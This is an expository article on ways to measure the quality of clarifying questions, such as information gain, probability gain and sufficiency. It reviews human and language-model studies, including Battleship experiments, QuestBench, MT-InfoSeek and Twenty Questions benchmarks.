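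Realised gain can be negative. Suppose the assistant that is 93% sure of a dinner for two asks "Is it for two?" and the user says no. The seven other sizes are now equally likely, so the entropy rises from 0.56 to 2.81 bits and the realised gain is −2.25 bits. The question was still good because it prevented a wrong booking. Expected gain can never be negative, and for this question it was 0.37 bits.

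### Why the total is the same in every won game

If all options are equally likely at the start and nobody removes one by mistake, the realised gains in a won game always add up to log₂ N. Suppose that the questions cut a list of 40 cities to 18, then to 7, and finally to 1. The gains are

(log₂ 40 − log₂ 18) + (log₂ 18 − log₂ 7) + (log₂ 7 − log₂ 1) = log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits.

The intermediate terms cancel, so any other route to a single city gives the same total. The average gain per turn is 5.32 divided by the number of turns, so it adds no information beyond the number of turns.

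Pedrozo and colleagues use gain per turn as a main measure in their city game, and their results show the problem. In five settings, the model could see the list of remaining cities and won every game. The total gain was 5.32 bits in all five:

| Model | Turns per game | Gain per turn (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 7.12 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 7.95 | 0.70 |
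| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 8.86 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on language games | 9.57 | 0.63 |

The two columns rank the models identically. (The gains are slightly higher than 5.32 divided by the average number of turns, probably because Pedrozo and colleagues calculated them game by game before averaging.)

The total uncertainty removed is more informative when a model loses. Qwen3-8B won only 8% of its games when it could neither see the list nor reason before asking, yet its questions removed 4.95 of the 5.32 bits. It gathered information slowly, using almost all of its 30 turns, but in most games it seems to have collected nearly enough and then failed to work out which city was left. Alternatively, the small model used to rule out cities may have made mistakes.

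Luck also affects how Pedrozo and colleagues judge whether models choose good questions. They extracted the questions that a model considered in its reasoning and calculated how much information each would have gained if asked. The models picked the best of these in only 19% to 36% of turns. But when the models could see the list, the best candidates gained 1.11 to 1.40 bits on average, and a yes-or-no question has an expected gain of at most 1 bit. The "best" questions must therefore include guesses that would have been lucky, so a model that sensibly passed over such a guess is counted as choosing badly.

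### Planning more than one question ahead

Choosing the question with the highest EIG at every step doesn't always lead to the shortest game. Suppose "the Italian place" could be any of five restaurants. The user's favourite has a 40% probability, and the other four have 15% each.

The most even split puts the favourite and one other restaurant on one side, for a total of 55%. Its expected gain is 0.993 bits, compared with 0.971 for asking about the favourite alone. But asking about the favourite first leads to fewer questions:

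- After the 55% split, the assistant needs two questions in total for three of the restaurants (including the favourite) and three questions for the other two. The average is 0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 = 2.3 questions.
- If it asks about the favourite first, it needs one question for the favourite and three for each of the others. The average is 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.2 questions.

Asking about the favourite removes slightly less uncertainty at first, but a "no" leaves four equally likely restaurants, which the assistant can halve twice. The more even split leaves groups that the assistant can't divide evenly.

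The difference is small in this example. But in simulations of a game in which players identify a person by asking yes-or-no questions, Nelson and colleagues find that choosing the question with the highest one-step gain falls short in many versions, sometimes by a clear margin. They criticise psychologists for often treating this choice as the ideal without checking whether it leads to the most efficient sequence of questions. Halving the options with each question is the best plan if the number of equally likely options is a power of two and the player may ask about any group of them. But real games often have unequal probabilities or allow only certain questions, such as those about visible features.

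The best full plan is hard to compute. Nelson and colleagues cite a proof by Hyafil and Rivest (1976) that finding it is NP-complete, which means that solving it exactly usually becomes impractical as the problem grows. Grand and colleagues look only one step ahead for a similar reason, and report that this is simple and works well in practice. A one-step score is a reasonable standard for most questions, but a player who scores slightly below the best one-step score may have planned better.

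### How close children and adults come

In *Children's sequential information search is sensitive to environmental probabilities*, Nelson, Divjak and colleagues (2014) avoided the one-step problem by searching exhaustively for the most efficient strategies. They used these strategies to judge the questions fourth-graders asked to identify an unknown object from its features. The children had good intuitions about which questions were useful. In Meder, Nelson and colleagues' *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults*, finding the best first question required planning ahead, and children aged about eight and ten searched as efficiently as adults.

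*Sources of Developmental Change in the Efficiency of Information Search* (Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues, 2016) compares children's and adults' questions in more detail. Participants saw 16 objects in nested groups, such as animals, birds and owls, and had to find out which of 14 groups lived on an imaginary planet. The experimenter could answer "yes", "no" or "some", so a question could be expected to remove more than 1 bit of uncertainty. At the start, asking about all animals was expected to remove about 1.3 bits, and asking about owls 0.75. On average, adults started with one of the largest groups in 1.87 of their three games, ten-year-olds in 1.13 and seven-year-olds in 0.41.

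Ruggeri and colleagues compared each of the participants' later questions with the best question available at that point and with randomly chosen ones. The participants' questions had an average expected gain of 0.83 bits, compared with 1.06 for the best questions and 0.50 for random ones. That is about 60% of the way from chance to the one-step optimum.

Many of the inefficient questions came after the participant already had enough information to name the solution:

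| Player | Questions per game | Questions after only one solution was left |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-olds | 4.92 | 1.28 |
| Ten-year-olds | 4.38 | 0.81 |
| Adults | 3.36 | 0.32 |
| Simulated one-step optimum | 2.85 | 0 |

Without these extra questions, the seven-year-olds would have needed about 3.6 questions and the adults about 3.0. Stopping too late accounts for more than half of the gap between the two groups. In a second experiment, new participants could only test single objects. Adults needed 4.11 tests, about the same as the simulated optimum of 4.17, while ten-year-olds needed 5.96 and seven-year-olds 7.79.

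In *Preschoolers' information search strategies*, Chai, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave a similar game to 67 children aged four to six, who could point at cards instead of putting questions into words. The children gave up a token for each card they tested and could exchange the remaining tokens for stickers. They still tested 10.75 cards on average, compared with 7.44 for a simulated player who picked cards at random and 4.44 for an optimal one.

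The children still chose better than at random, needing 6.28 cards to reach the point where only one solution was left. The simulated players stopped there, while the children went on to test another 4.46 cards on average. Chai and colleagues then also removed tests whose result the child could have inferred from earlier ones, which lowered the children's count to 4.03, level with the optimal player. But the same correction lowered the random player's count to 4.61, so almost any way of choosing cards looks good once the uninformative tests are removed. The children's main difficulty was recognising what they could already infer.

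Some of the extra tests may have been sensible from the child's point of view. Their calculated gain is 0 only for an ideal observer, who trusts every answer and draws every conclusion from it. Chai and colleagues suggest that it can make sense for a child to confirm an answer when unsure about the feedback or about which solutions are possible. The formula for unreliable answers supports this, since even a small chance of error gives a repeated question some value.

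## A good question gets what the task needs

A question can remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the asker does next. *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) gives the example of asking whether a mushroom is poisonous. The answer matters only to someone who plans to eat the mushroom. But the question's expected information gain (EIG) is the same whether or not the asker plans to eat it, because EIG depends only on what the asker believes. If information counts only when it improves a decision, the score has to include the decision too.

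EIG still suits basic research and curiosity, where people want to know something for its own sake. An assistant booking a dinner can't justify interrupting the user with a question on those grounds.

### The chance of guessing right

The simplest decision is a single guess. Probability gain is the amount by which a question is expected to raise the chance that this guess is correct:

probability gain = Σ P(a) × (highest probability of any hypothesis after a) − (highest probability before).

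Suppose there are seven hypotheses. The first has a probability of 0.26, the second 0.24, and the other five 0.10 each. Without asking anything, the best guess is right 26% of the time. Two possible questions compare as follows:

| Question | Expected information gain | Chance of a correct guess afterwards | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it one of the first two? | 1.00 bit | 0.36 | 0.10 |
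| Is it the first? | 0.83 bits | 0.50 | 0.24 |

After a yes-or-no question, the asker guesses the most likely remaining hypothesis. If the question is "Is it one of the first two?", the asker guesses the first hypothesis after a "yes" and one of the five unlikely ones after a "no", and is right with probability 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36. "Is it the first?" separates the two most likely hypotheses, so the asker is right if either of them is true, with probability 0.26 + 0.24 = 0.50.

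Which question is better depends on whether the asker can ask more questions afterwards. An asker who has to guess straight away should ask about the first hypothesis. If the asker can continue until one hypothesis is left, it is better to start with the even split, which leads to an average of 2.70 questions instead of 2.88, provided every later question is the best available.

Probability gain is a poor guide early in a long game. If 16 objects are equally likely, asking about eight of them raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/16 to 2/16, and so does asking about one. Ruggeri and colleagues seem to have missed this in their experiments about Toma, a monster who is often late for school. They write that probability gain would have led to the same predictions as information gain. But in one condition of the first experiment, Toma had six equally likely reasons for being late, and children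 compared a question that covered three reasons with a question that covered one. The first question has an EIG of 1 bit and the second has an EIG of 0.65 bits, but both raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/6 to 2/6, so probability gain predicts no preference.

A question has zero probability gain if no answer would change the guess. Suppose the assistant that is 93% sure of a dinner for two asks "Is it for two?", and one answer in ten is wrong. After a "no", two is still about ten times as likely as any other single party size. An assistant that has to book now will therefore book for two whatever the answer, even though the question removes 0.16 bits of uncertainty on average.

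### When some mistakes cost more than others

Many tasks involve several guesses, and the number of wrong ones matters. Rothe and colleagues use a version of Battleship with three ships, each two to four tiles long, on a grid of 36 tiles, which allows about 1.6 million boards. The player uncovers some tiles, then colours in the rest from memory and inference, and earns a point for each correct tile. Expected savings is the number of colouring errors a question should prevent.

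To calculate it, Rothe and colleagues start with the probability p of each colour on each tile. They assume that players choose colours in proportion to these probabilities, so the expected number of errors on a tile is

Σ p × (1 − p),

summed over the colours. A tile that is equally likely to be blue or water adds 0.5 errors, and one that is 90% likely to be water adds 0.18. The expected savings of a question are the total over all tiles before the question, minus the average total after it. (A player who always paints the likeliest colour would make only 0.10 errors on the second tile, so the score depends partly on how the asker is assumed to act.)

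"How many tiles are occupied by ships?" has a high EIG because every answer rules out many boards, but its expected savings are low because knowing the total doesn't help much in predicting the colour of any particular tile.

Two questions can have the same EIG but different expected savings. Suppose there are two tiles, each equally likely to be ship or water, independently of the other. "Are the two tiles the same?" has an EIG of 1 bit, but its expected savings are zero because each tile is still equally likely to be ship or water after either answer. "Is the left tile a ship?" also has an EIG of 1 bit, but its expected savings are half an error.

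Errors can also differ in how bad they are. Decision theorists handle this with the expected value of perfect information, which compares the best the asker can do after hearing a true answer with the best they can do now:

value = Σ P(a) × (best expected outcome after a) − (best expected outcome now).

Suppose the assistant is ordering a set menu for the dinner. The guests are equally likely to prefer red or white wine, and the wrong colour loses 1 unit of enjoyment. There is a 5% chance that a guest has a nut allergy. Serving nuts to that guest would lose 100 units, while a nut-free menu loses 2 units because the food is duller. Without asking, the assistant should choose the nut-free menu and lose 2 units. If it asks, it needs the nut-free menu only 5% of the time, so the average loss is 0.1 units.

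| Question | Expected information gain | Probability gain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or white wine? | 1.00 bit | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Does anyone have a nut allergy? | 0.29 bits | 0.05 | 1.9 |

The allergy question scores much lower on both of the other measures, but it is worth almost four times as much. Probability gain doesn't reflect this because it counts every wrong guess as equally bad.

The numbers are hard to find. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) trained a neural network to rank clarifying questions by a version of this idea, in which a good question is one whose expected answer will be useful. They collected about 77,000 posts from three StackExchange forums about computers, where readers often ask for a missing detail before helping with a problem. Each post was paired with a clarifying question and its answer. The network ranked questions significantly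 better than the baselines when compared with expert judgments on 500 samples. But it had to learn from examples what a useful answer looks like, because forum posts don't include numbers for how useful each answer would be.

### One missing fact

Researchers can avoid estimating how useful a question is if they build the task themselves. They start with a problem that has a definite answer, remove a fact that the answer depends on, and check whether the model asks for it. They score sufficiency, which means whether the information the model obtains settles the answer.

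*QuestBench* tests whether a model can ask for the one fact a problem is missing. Li and colleagues describe each problem as a set of variables, the rules that connect them, the values already known and a target to work out. A question is correct if any answer to it would be enough to determine the target, so scoring requires no probabilities or costs. The model picks from a list of questions, and in some problems several are correct.

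The problems cover arithmetic, logic and planning. In the logic problems, the model gets rules about a person named Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and has to find out whether she has some other property. In the planning problems, it has to find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked.

Some planning problems need no question. The model may not know where every block is, but if the shortest plan is the same for every arrangement that is still possible, it already has enough information to plan. The correct choice is then "No questions needed", even though a question about the blocks could have a positive expected information gain.

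Li and colleagues tested models between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The best scores were 99% on arithmetic written as equations and 94% on word problems, but only 50% on logic and 47% on planning. A simple search program found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 94% of the planning problems, so the problems contained the information the models needed.

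A model that can solve a problem when given all the facts may still fail to ask for a missing one. Li and colleagues kept only the problems that a model could solve once they restored the missing fact. On the planning problems that remained, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the right question 54% of the time, compared with 47% on all the planning problems. On logic problems, it scored 37% on both sets.

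### Several missing facts

When more than one fact is missing, a necessary question may provide no information about the answer on its own. For example, a stairway light might have a switch at each end and be on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing one position doesn't change the odds that the light is on, but knowing both settles it. A one-step EIG score would therefore give the first question 0 bits, although nobody can work out the answer without it.

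MT-InfoSeek, which Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, extends the approach to as many as four missing facts. It has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, gene regulation and medicine, plus games of Twenty Questions. For all but the games, it defines a minimal sufficient set, a smallest group of facts that determines the answer whatever their values are.

In their example, the asker knows that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle:

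| Animal | Has gills | Lays eggs | Has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | no | no |
| Dolphin | no | no | no |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
| Turtle | no | yes | no |

(The table lists the shark as live-bearing, as most shark species are.) All three facts identify any of the animals, but no two are enough for every animal. Without the fact about feathers, for example, the penguin and the turtle look the same. The minimal sufficient set therefore has three facts.

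Identifying a particular animal can take fewer questions. For the shark, "Does it have gills?" is enough. Huang and colleagues mistakenly write that the penguin takes all three questions, when "Does it have feathers?" already identifies it. An asker who adapts to the answers never needs more than two questions here. They can ask about eggs first, then about feathers if the answer is yes or gills if it is no. An asker needs the full set only when requesting all the facts at once, so a score that required the full set would penalise an efficient asker. Huang and colleagues' main measure, final sufficiency, avoids this by counting a conversation as successful if what the model learned leaves only one possible answer.

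They test models in three ways:

1. The model says how many facts are missing.
2. The model names a minimal sufficient set, with or without being told its size.
3. The model asks for facts over several turns and decides when to answer.

The third test uses the same opening information with different hidden answers, so a model can't do well by always guessing the most likely one. In the logic puzzles, a program gives replies that always fit the rules but keep the answer open as long as possible, which also prevents lucky shortcuts.

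### How the models did

In the logic puzzles, models nearly always noticed that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. Across the 17 model versions that Huang and colleagues list, the average share of correct counts was 81% with one fact missing, 42% with two and 24% with three. The puzzles with two missing facts are the fairest test of bias, because the options included two numbers below the correct one and two above. On these puzzles, models chose too low a number more than four times as often as too high a number.

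Knowing how many facts were missing didn't help much with identifying them. When two facts were missing, Gemini-3-Flash named the right set in 22% of the puzzles if it didn't know the number and 34.5% if it did. Most models could solve nearly all of the puzzles once they had every fact, so weak reasoning from complete information explains little of the difficulty.

Scoring a named set is complicated because 97% of the logic puzzles have more than one minimal sufficient set. Huang and colleagues picked one set for each puzzle and barred questions about the alternatives. They then repeated the conversations with four models, using different sets. Final sufficiency rose by at most 7 percentage points, and most changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

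The conversations show large differences between models. The middle columns give the share of logic puzzles in which the model obtained sufficient information:

| Model | One fact missing | Two missing | Three missing | Correct answers with three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning effort | 97.8% | 94.0% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 93.5% |
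| Gemini-3-Flash | 94.5% | 60.3% | 40.5% | 67.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.0% | 49.0% | 27.5% | 61.8% |

The last column makes the weaker askers look better than they are. Each puzzle appears twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, so a model that guesses without enough information should be right half the time. Gemini-3.1-Pro had enough information in 38% of the puzzles. If it answered those correctly and guessed on the rest, it should have been right about 69% of the time overall, which is almost exactly its score.

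The ranking doesn't carry over to other subjects. In one of the gene tasks, models get the rules by which genes switch each other on and off and must predict the state the network settles into. With four facts missing, Gemini-3.1-Pro obtained sufficient information in 91% of cases and GPT-5 in 63%, although GPT-5 did better than Gemini-3.1-Pro on the logic tasks. Huang and colleagues ran Gemini-3.1-Pro under fewer conditions than the other models. A single score for how well a model asks questions could therefore mislead a developer.

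### Stopping too early or too late

Some models fail mainly because they stop too soon. When three facts were missing, Gemini-3-Flash asked an average of only 2.8 questions per puzzle. Huang and colleagues tested how much early stopping matters by rejecting any answer that a model gave before it had asked three questions of its own choosing. Sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B and from 56.0% to 65.7% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B did not improve reliably. The rejection also told the models that they lacked information, so the Qwen models would probably do worse without that correction.

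GPT-5, by contrast, kept asking questions after it had enough information in 81.5% of the puzzles with three facts missing. Final sufficiency doesn't penalise this. A model that asked for every available fact would get a perfect score, so the measure should be paired with a count of questions. Some extra questions may be worthwhile for a model that can't detect when it has enough information. Models that asked more unnecessary questions also tended to reach sufficiency more often, and the correlation rose from 0.32 with one fact missing to 0.67 with three.

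Scoring only the opening question would also be a mistake. Huang and colleagues compared conversations where the first question was correct with those where the first was wrong but the second was correct. In the logic puzzles with two or three missing facts, final sufficiency differed by no more than 5 percentage points for 12 of the 14 models. A test like *QuestBench*, which ends after one question, can't detect this recovery.

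### The order of the questions

The medical problems come from 59 diagnostic procedures, in which each finding determines what the doctor should check next. For pelvic pain, for example, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Huang and colleagues hid the last facts on a path through the procedure, added irrelevant questions from other procedures, and recorded the order in which models asked questions.

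GPT-5-mini gave the correct recommendation in 82% of 61 cases when it obtained all three missing facts in the right order, and in 62% of 60 cases when it obtained them in a different order.

This is weaker evidence for the importance of order than it seems. The model has the facts in both groups, and a perfect reasoner would give the same recommendation in either. A model that doesn't know the procedure is likely to ask in the wrong order and also to misread the results, so ignorance could explain both. Consistent with this, when Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the text of all 59 procedures, its accuracy was 98% with the right order and 93% with the wrong one, though only 15 cases had the wrong order. In a real clinic, order would also matter because the right order can spare a patient an unnecessary test.

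### Questions without a clear answer

In Twenty Questions, the model can ask anything, so there is no fixed list of facts from which Huang and colleagues could calculate a minimal sufficient set. They instead track EIG and pass mass, which is the total probability of the remaining candidates for which a question has no clear yes-or-no answer.

"Is it a living thing?" has a clear answer for an oak and for a rock, but not for a Christmas tree. If the asker gives the oak a probability of 0.5, the Christmas tree 0.3 and the rock 0.2, the question has a pass mass of 0.3, the total probability of the objects for which it has no clear answer.

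For most models, pass mass rose during the game. These models quickly narrowed the candidates to one category, such as a kind of animal or tool, and then had trouble telling similar things apart. A high pass mass is a warning sign, but some of the stronger models did well despite it. If the answerer can't say yes or no, that reply is itself evidence for the Christmas tree.

### When nobody knows what the task needs

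Scoring by sufficiency only works if somebody knows in advance everything the task requires. Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues do, because they removed the missing facts themselves. A user who asks for help planning a holiday has no such list, may not know what they want until they hear the options, and may be happy with several different plans. Huang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their problems always have a sufficient set, while some real gaps can't be closed with any available evidence. They also treat every question as equally burdensome.

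Sufficiency also doesn't account for how good a guess would have been. The assistant that is 93% sure the dinner is for two lacks sufficient information until it asks, and so does an assistant that has no idea how many people are coming. Under a value score, the first assistant should ask only if a wrong booking would be bad enough to justify interrupting the user.

One alternative is to use more realistic cases and score the outcome. *MediQ* (2024) gives a model acting as a doctor part of a patient's information and lets it question a second model acting as the patient. After each reply, the doctor model either asks another question or gives a diagnosis or other final answer. This test doesn't need a list of required facts, but a model can also answer correctly from prior knowledge. The 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60% to 70% of these cases right without asking anything, and the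 complete record raised its score by only 22 to 28 percentage points, so good questions can't improve its score by more than that.

A partial remedy is to change only the part of the system that asks. *ALFA* (2025) uses *MediQ* to compare models trained to ask clinical questions, and always uses the same Llama model to decide when to stop asking and what to answer. All the askers then benefit equally from what the Llama model already knows, so differences in accuracy can be traced to their questions. This shows which asker works better with that Llama model, but not which question in a conversation helped or what the asker failed to find out.

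The objection limits where sufficiency can be used more than it undermines the results. When the logic puzzles were missing three facts, Gemini-3.1-Pro answered most of them without sufficient information, and its final answers alone would not have shown this. Many practical tasks also have written requirements, such as the fields of a booking form or the steps of a medical guideline, and a developer can hide some of them to test an assistant. No such list exists for open-ended requests like the posts that Rao and Daumé collected, so they had to ask experts which questions were good.

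## A good question is one that people judge to be good

Two questions can ask for the same information and still differ in quality. Suppose a dinner party could be any size from one to eight. Many users would understand "How many people are coming?" but not "What is the cardinality of the dining party?", yet both questions have an expected information gain (EIG) of 3 bits, because EIG depends only on the possible answers.

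Users also have to know the answer, and finding it shouldn't take more effort than it saves. *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) compares asking people whether they earned more than a certain amount with asking exactly how much they earned. The exact figure provides more bits of information, since it also shows whether they earned more than that amount. But if the task depends only on whether the income is above a limit, searching through payslips for the exact figure wastes the user's time.

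Decision theory can account for the costs of asking a question. Rothe and colleagues point out that a question's value can include how hard it is to answer and what it reveals about the asker's intentions. But someone would have to put a number on each of these, and nobody knows how to weigh a user's irritation against the information gained. The case for human judgement is that a person reading the question can weigh everything at once, but this depends on whether people can tell a good question from a mediocre one.

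### People judge questions better than they write them

Rothe and colleagues tested this with their version of Battleship. In the first experiment, 40 people saw 18 partly uncovered boards and typed one question about each. They could ask any question whose answer was a single piece of information, such as a number or a coordinate, but couldn't combine two questions. Of the 720 questions, 605 followed the rules and were simple enough to score. The researchers wrote each one as a small program that works out the answer for any board, and ran it on all the boards that were still possible.

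Only 13% of people's questions asked about a single tile, the only kind of question ordinary Battleship allows. These had an average EIG of 0.75 bits, compared with 1.26 bits for the rest. Nearly half of all the questions were about the size of the ships. People also adapted their questions to the board. When Rothe and colleagues shuffled the questions among the boards 100 times, the average EIG was lower than with the original pairing every time.

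But people rarely asked the best questions. On every board, most questions scored well below the top score. On one board, "At what location is the top left part of the purple ship?" was a very good question because the answer gives the ship's position and may also reveal something about its size and direction. Only four people asked it, and Rothe and colleagues admit they hadn't thought of it themselves.

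In the next two experiments, new participants ranked six of these questions for each board from best to worst. In the last experiment, they also received the answer to their top question and then coloured in the rest of the board for money. The table shows how closely EIG and expected savings (the colouring mistakes a question should prevent) correlated with the number of people who asked a question (first row) or its average rank (other rows). A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

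| Experiment | People | Task | Correlation with EIG | Correlation with expected savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Write a question | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 45 | Rank six questions | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 41 | Rank six questions, then use the answer | 0.87 | 0.86 |

People choose questions better than they produce them, and the set of questions used doesn't explain this gap. For the same six questions per board, the correlation between expected information gain (EIG) and the number of people who had asked each question was −0.04. Children show the gap too, so it probably reflects something general about asking questions.

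Rothe and colleagues think the difficulty is in searching for a good question. The number of possible questions is practically endless, and people may settle for the first decent one that comes to mind. They doubt that laziness is to blame, because the incentives were much the same in the first two experiments. But similar incentives don't rule out laziness, since people earned 20 cents for any valid question, however dull, and typing a clever question takes more effort than sorting a list. Either way, the questions people write are a poor standard for AI systems, and it is better to use the questions they prefer.

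People's preferences also seem to reflect what they need the answer for. For 36 of the 45 people in the second experiment and 30 of the 41 in the third, expected savings predicted their top choices better than EIG did. The evidence is mixed, though, since the average ranks in the second experiment followed EIG more closely.

### How far to trust a human judge

Correlations near 0.9 overstate how well human judges would do in most tests of AI systems. Rothe and colleagues picked each set of six questions to differ widely in EIG and popularity, which made them easier to rank. On one board nobody had written a strong question, so the six were more alike, and the correlation almost disappeared. Questions from two AI models may well be just as hard to rank.

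The ranks were also averages over more than 40 people, and averaging cancels out much of the individual error. Single judges are less consistent. In the second experiment, people named their favourite question right after ranking the six, and in 26% of cases it wasn't the one they had just ranked first. The single annotator who compared pairs of questions for Huang and colleagues agreed with EIG 76.5% of the time. A developer who relies on one rater per question should expect agreement closer to that figure.

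The judges in Battleship also knew what the asker knew. Before ranking the questions, they uncovered the same tiles and marked where ships could still be. Someone who rates a clarifying question about an unfamiliar software project has no such preparation, and may give a high rating to a question that the project's documents already answer.

Finally, Rothe and colleagues told people to rank the questions by how informative they were. The imaginary partner knew the whole board and always answered honestly, so no question could confuse or annoy anyone. The experiments are good evidence that people can do roughly what the formulas do. They don't test whether people are also good at judging clarity and effort, which is the main reason for asking people.

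### Even splits that sound wrong

Some questions get nearly perfect scores although few people would want to answer them. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had language models play Twenty Questions with a list of possible items. In one set of instructions, they told the model to ask questions that split the items into "yes" and "no" groups whose sizes differ by at most one. GPT-4.1 sometimes asked whether the item's name was longer than seven characters, or whether a breed's name was a single word. Such questions can split the list in half, as halving the alphabet did on Polish television.

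Cui and colleagues call these questions unnatural and object that people may find them hard to answer. How serious this is depends on the answerer. Somebody who is thinking of a dog breed can count the letters, even if it's tedious. A patient can't say whether the name of an undiagnosed disease starts with a letter from A to M, because the name is what the doctor is trying to find out. (The models didn't ask such questions when their instructions cast them as a doctor or a car mechanic.)

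Cui and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of instructions, which told the models to avoid questions about such things as the number of words in a name. The table shows how many questions the models needed for the hardest item on each list when they simply proposed one question at a time:

| List | GPT-4.1, even splits | GPT-4.1, natural questions | Qwen 2.5, even splits | Qwen 2.5, natural questions |
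|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 common items | 11.7 | 13.8 | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| 128 animals, dishes, scientists and weapons | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 19.2 |
| 25 cat and dog breeds | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

On the two longer lists, natural questions took one to five extra turns. We can't attribute the whole increase to naturalness, because the second set of instructions also dropped the requirement for even splits. A fairer test would keep that requirement and add only the ban.

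A person may be unable to answer a question even if it avoids wordplay. One of the medical questions that Cui and colleagues consider reasonably natural asks whether the disease is "primarily associated with an infection or inflammation", which few patients would know. They point out that a doctor could rephrase such a question, use it as a mental checklist or order a test, but a chatbot that talks directly to the patient needs a question the patient can answer. They also say that naturalness is difficult to measure, so for now a person has to decide which questions are natural.

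### Questions that confirm what the asker believes

People also ask questions that seem to have no informational value. *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task* (Testoni, Bernardi and Ruggeri, 2023) examines about 19,000 games of GuessWhat, in which two people look at the same photograph and one asks yes-or-no questions to find out which object the other has been assigned. The guesser pays a small fee for each question and has only one guess.

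After the answers had ruled out every object but one, players asked 1.13 more questions on average. In one game, the player had learned that the target was a clock without the word "TRAIN" above it. The player then asked whether it had "STATION" above it, and guessed after the answer was yes. Testoni and colleagues call these confirmation questions and suggest that players ask them to check their conclusion before guessing.

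People also ask uninformative questions at the start of the game. In photographs with many objects, 9% of people's first questions had an EIG of zero, compared with 2% for a simulated player that divided the objects at random. For example, players asked "Is it an animal?" when every candidate was an animal. Half of the informative first questions got a "yes", compared with two thirds of the uninformative ones. Testoni and colleagues think players ask the uninformative ones to make sure both sides have the same set of objects in mind.

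These motives are a hypothesis, since nobody asked the players. Confirmation is a plausible motive because a wrong guess loses the game and an extra question does little harm. Many users would also want an assistant to ask "So that's a table for four on Friday at seven?" before it pays a deposit, even though it may learn nothing new from the answer.

Some of the questions with zero EIG may have been informative. Testoni and colleagues used a computer model to work out which objects each answer eliminated, and the model sometimes made mistakes. It kept the true target among the candidates 86% of the time, about as often as people did on the same task. If it wrongly removed an object that the player was still considering, a useful question would look redundant. The answers also suggest that some of these questions were informative. Someone who has correctly settled on one object and asks about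 it should nearly always hear "yes", but 30% of the questions after the last elimination got some other reply. In those cases, the player probably still had the wrong object in mind or hadn't decided.

Testoni and colleagues looked only at games that the players won, so their data can't show whether asking a confirmation question helps players win. To find out, they would have to compare how often players win with and without one, among players who were equally close to the answer.

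The simulated player also shows how hard it is to compare people with a formula. Until one object was left, its random splits had a slightly higher average EIG than people's questions. But the simulation could separate any group of objects from any other without putting the difference into words, while a person who wants to ask about the dog, the lamp and the second chair from the left has to find something they have in common.

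### Comparing AI questions with human ones

To test clarifying questions on a large scale, researchers first had to collect some. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues released Qulac, a collection of more than 10,000 questions and answers for search engines, in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019). It covers 762 combinations of a search topic and something specific a user might want to know about it. Crowd workers wrote questions for each topic, and a second round of crowdsourcing supplied the answers (*Guided Transformer*, 2020). A system could then choose one of these questions and use the stored answer to improve its search. Choosing a single good question made the top result relevant more than twice as often. *ConvAI3* (2020) introduced ClariQ, a later challenge on generating clarifying questions in a dialogue.

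Stored answers don't help when a system writes a question that isn't in the collection. The easiest alternative is to compare the new question with one that a person wrote for the same request. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE do this by counting the words and short phrases the two share. Toles and colleagues list nine papers on generating questions, from 2018 to 2024, that used such measures.

They object that word overlap ignores whether a question obtains useful information and how difficult it is to answer. In one of their examples, a model needs the dates when the president Roger O. Egeberg served under was in office, and it already has the information that this president was Nixon. A person asked, "During what years did Nixon serve as president?" GPT-4o generated, "Under which president did Roger O. Egeberg serve as Assistant Secretary…" This question is useless because the model already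 has the answer, yet it contains four of the eight words in the human question. "When was Nixon in office?" would obtain the missing dates, but it contains only one of the eight.

Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would reward a model for asking what people ask, and the Battleship results show that people rarely ask the best question. A model that asked where the top left part of the purple ship was would have matched only four of the 40 people and scored badly against most of the others.

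### Scoring a question by what it obtains

Toles and colleagues propose to measure the effect of the answer instead. They took trivia questions that require several facts and deleted one of the facts. The model under test writes a question, a second model replies with whichever of about 40 facts seems to answer it best, and a third model uses the reply to answer the trivia question. The score is the share of the lost performance that the reply restores:

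recovery = (result with the reply − result without it) / (result with all the facts − result without the reply).

On 400 test cases, the third model scored 53.0 points with a fact missing and 71.7 with all the facts. After questions written by a person, it scored 68.8, recovering about 84% of the 18.7-point difference. GPT-4o's questions recovered 46%. The models date from 2024, so the size of this gap is mainly of historical interest.

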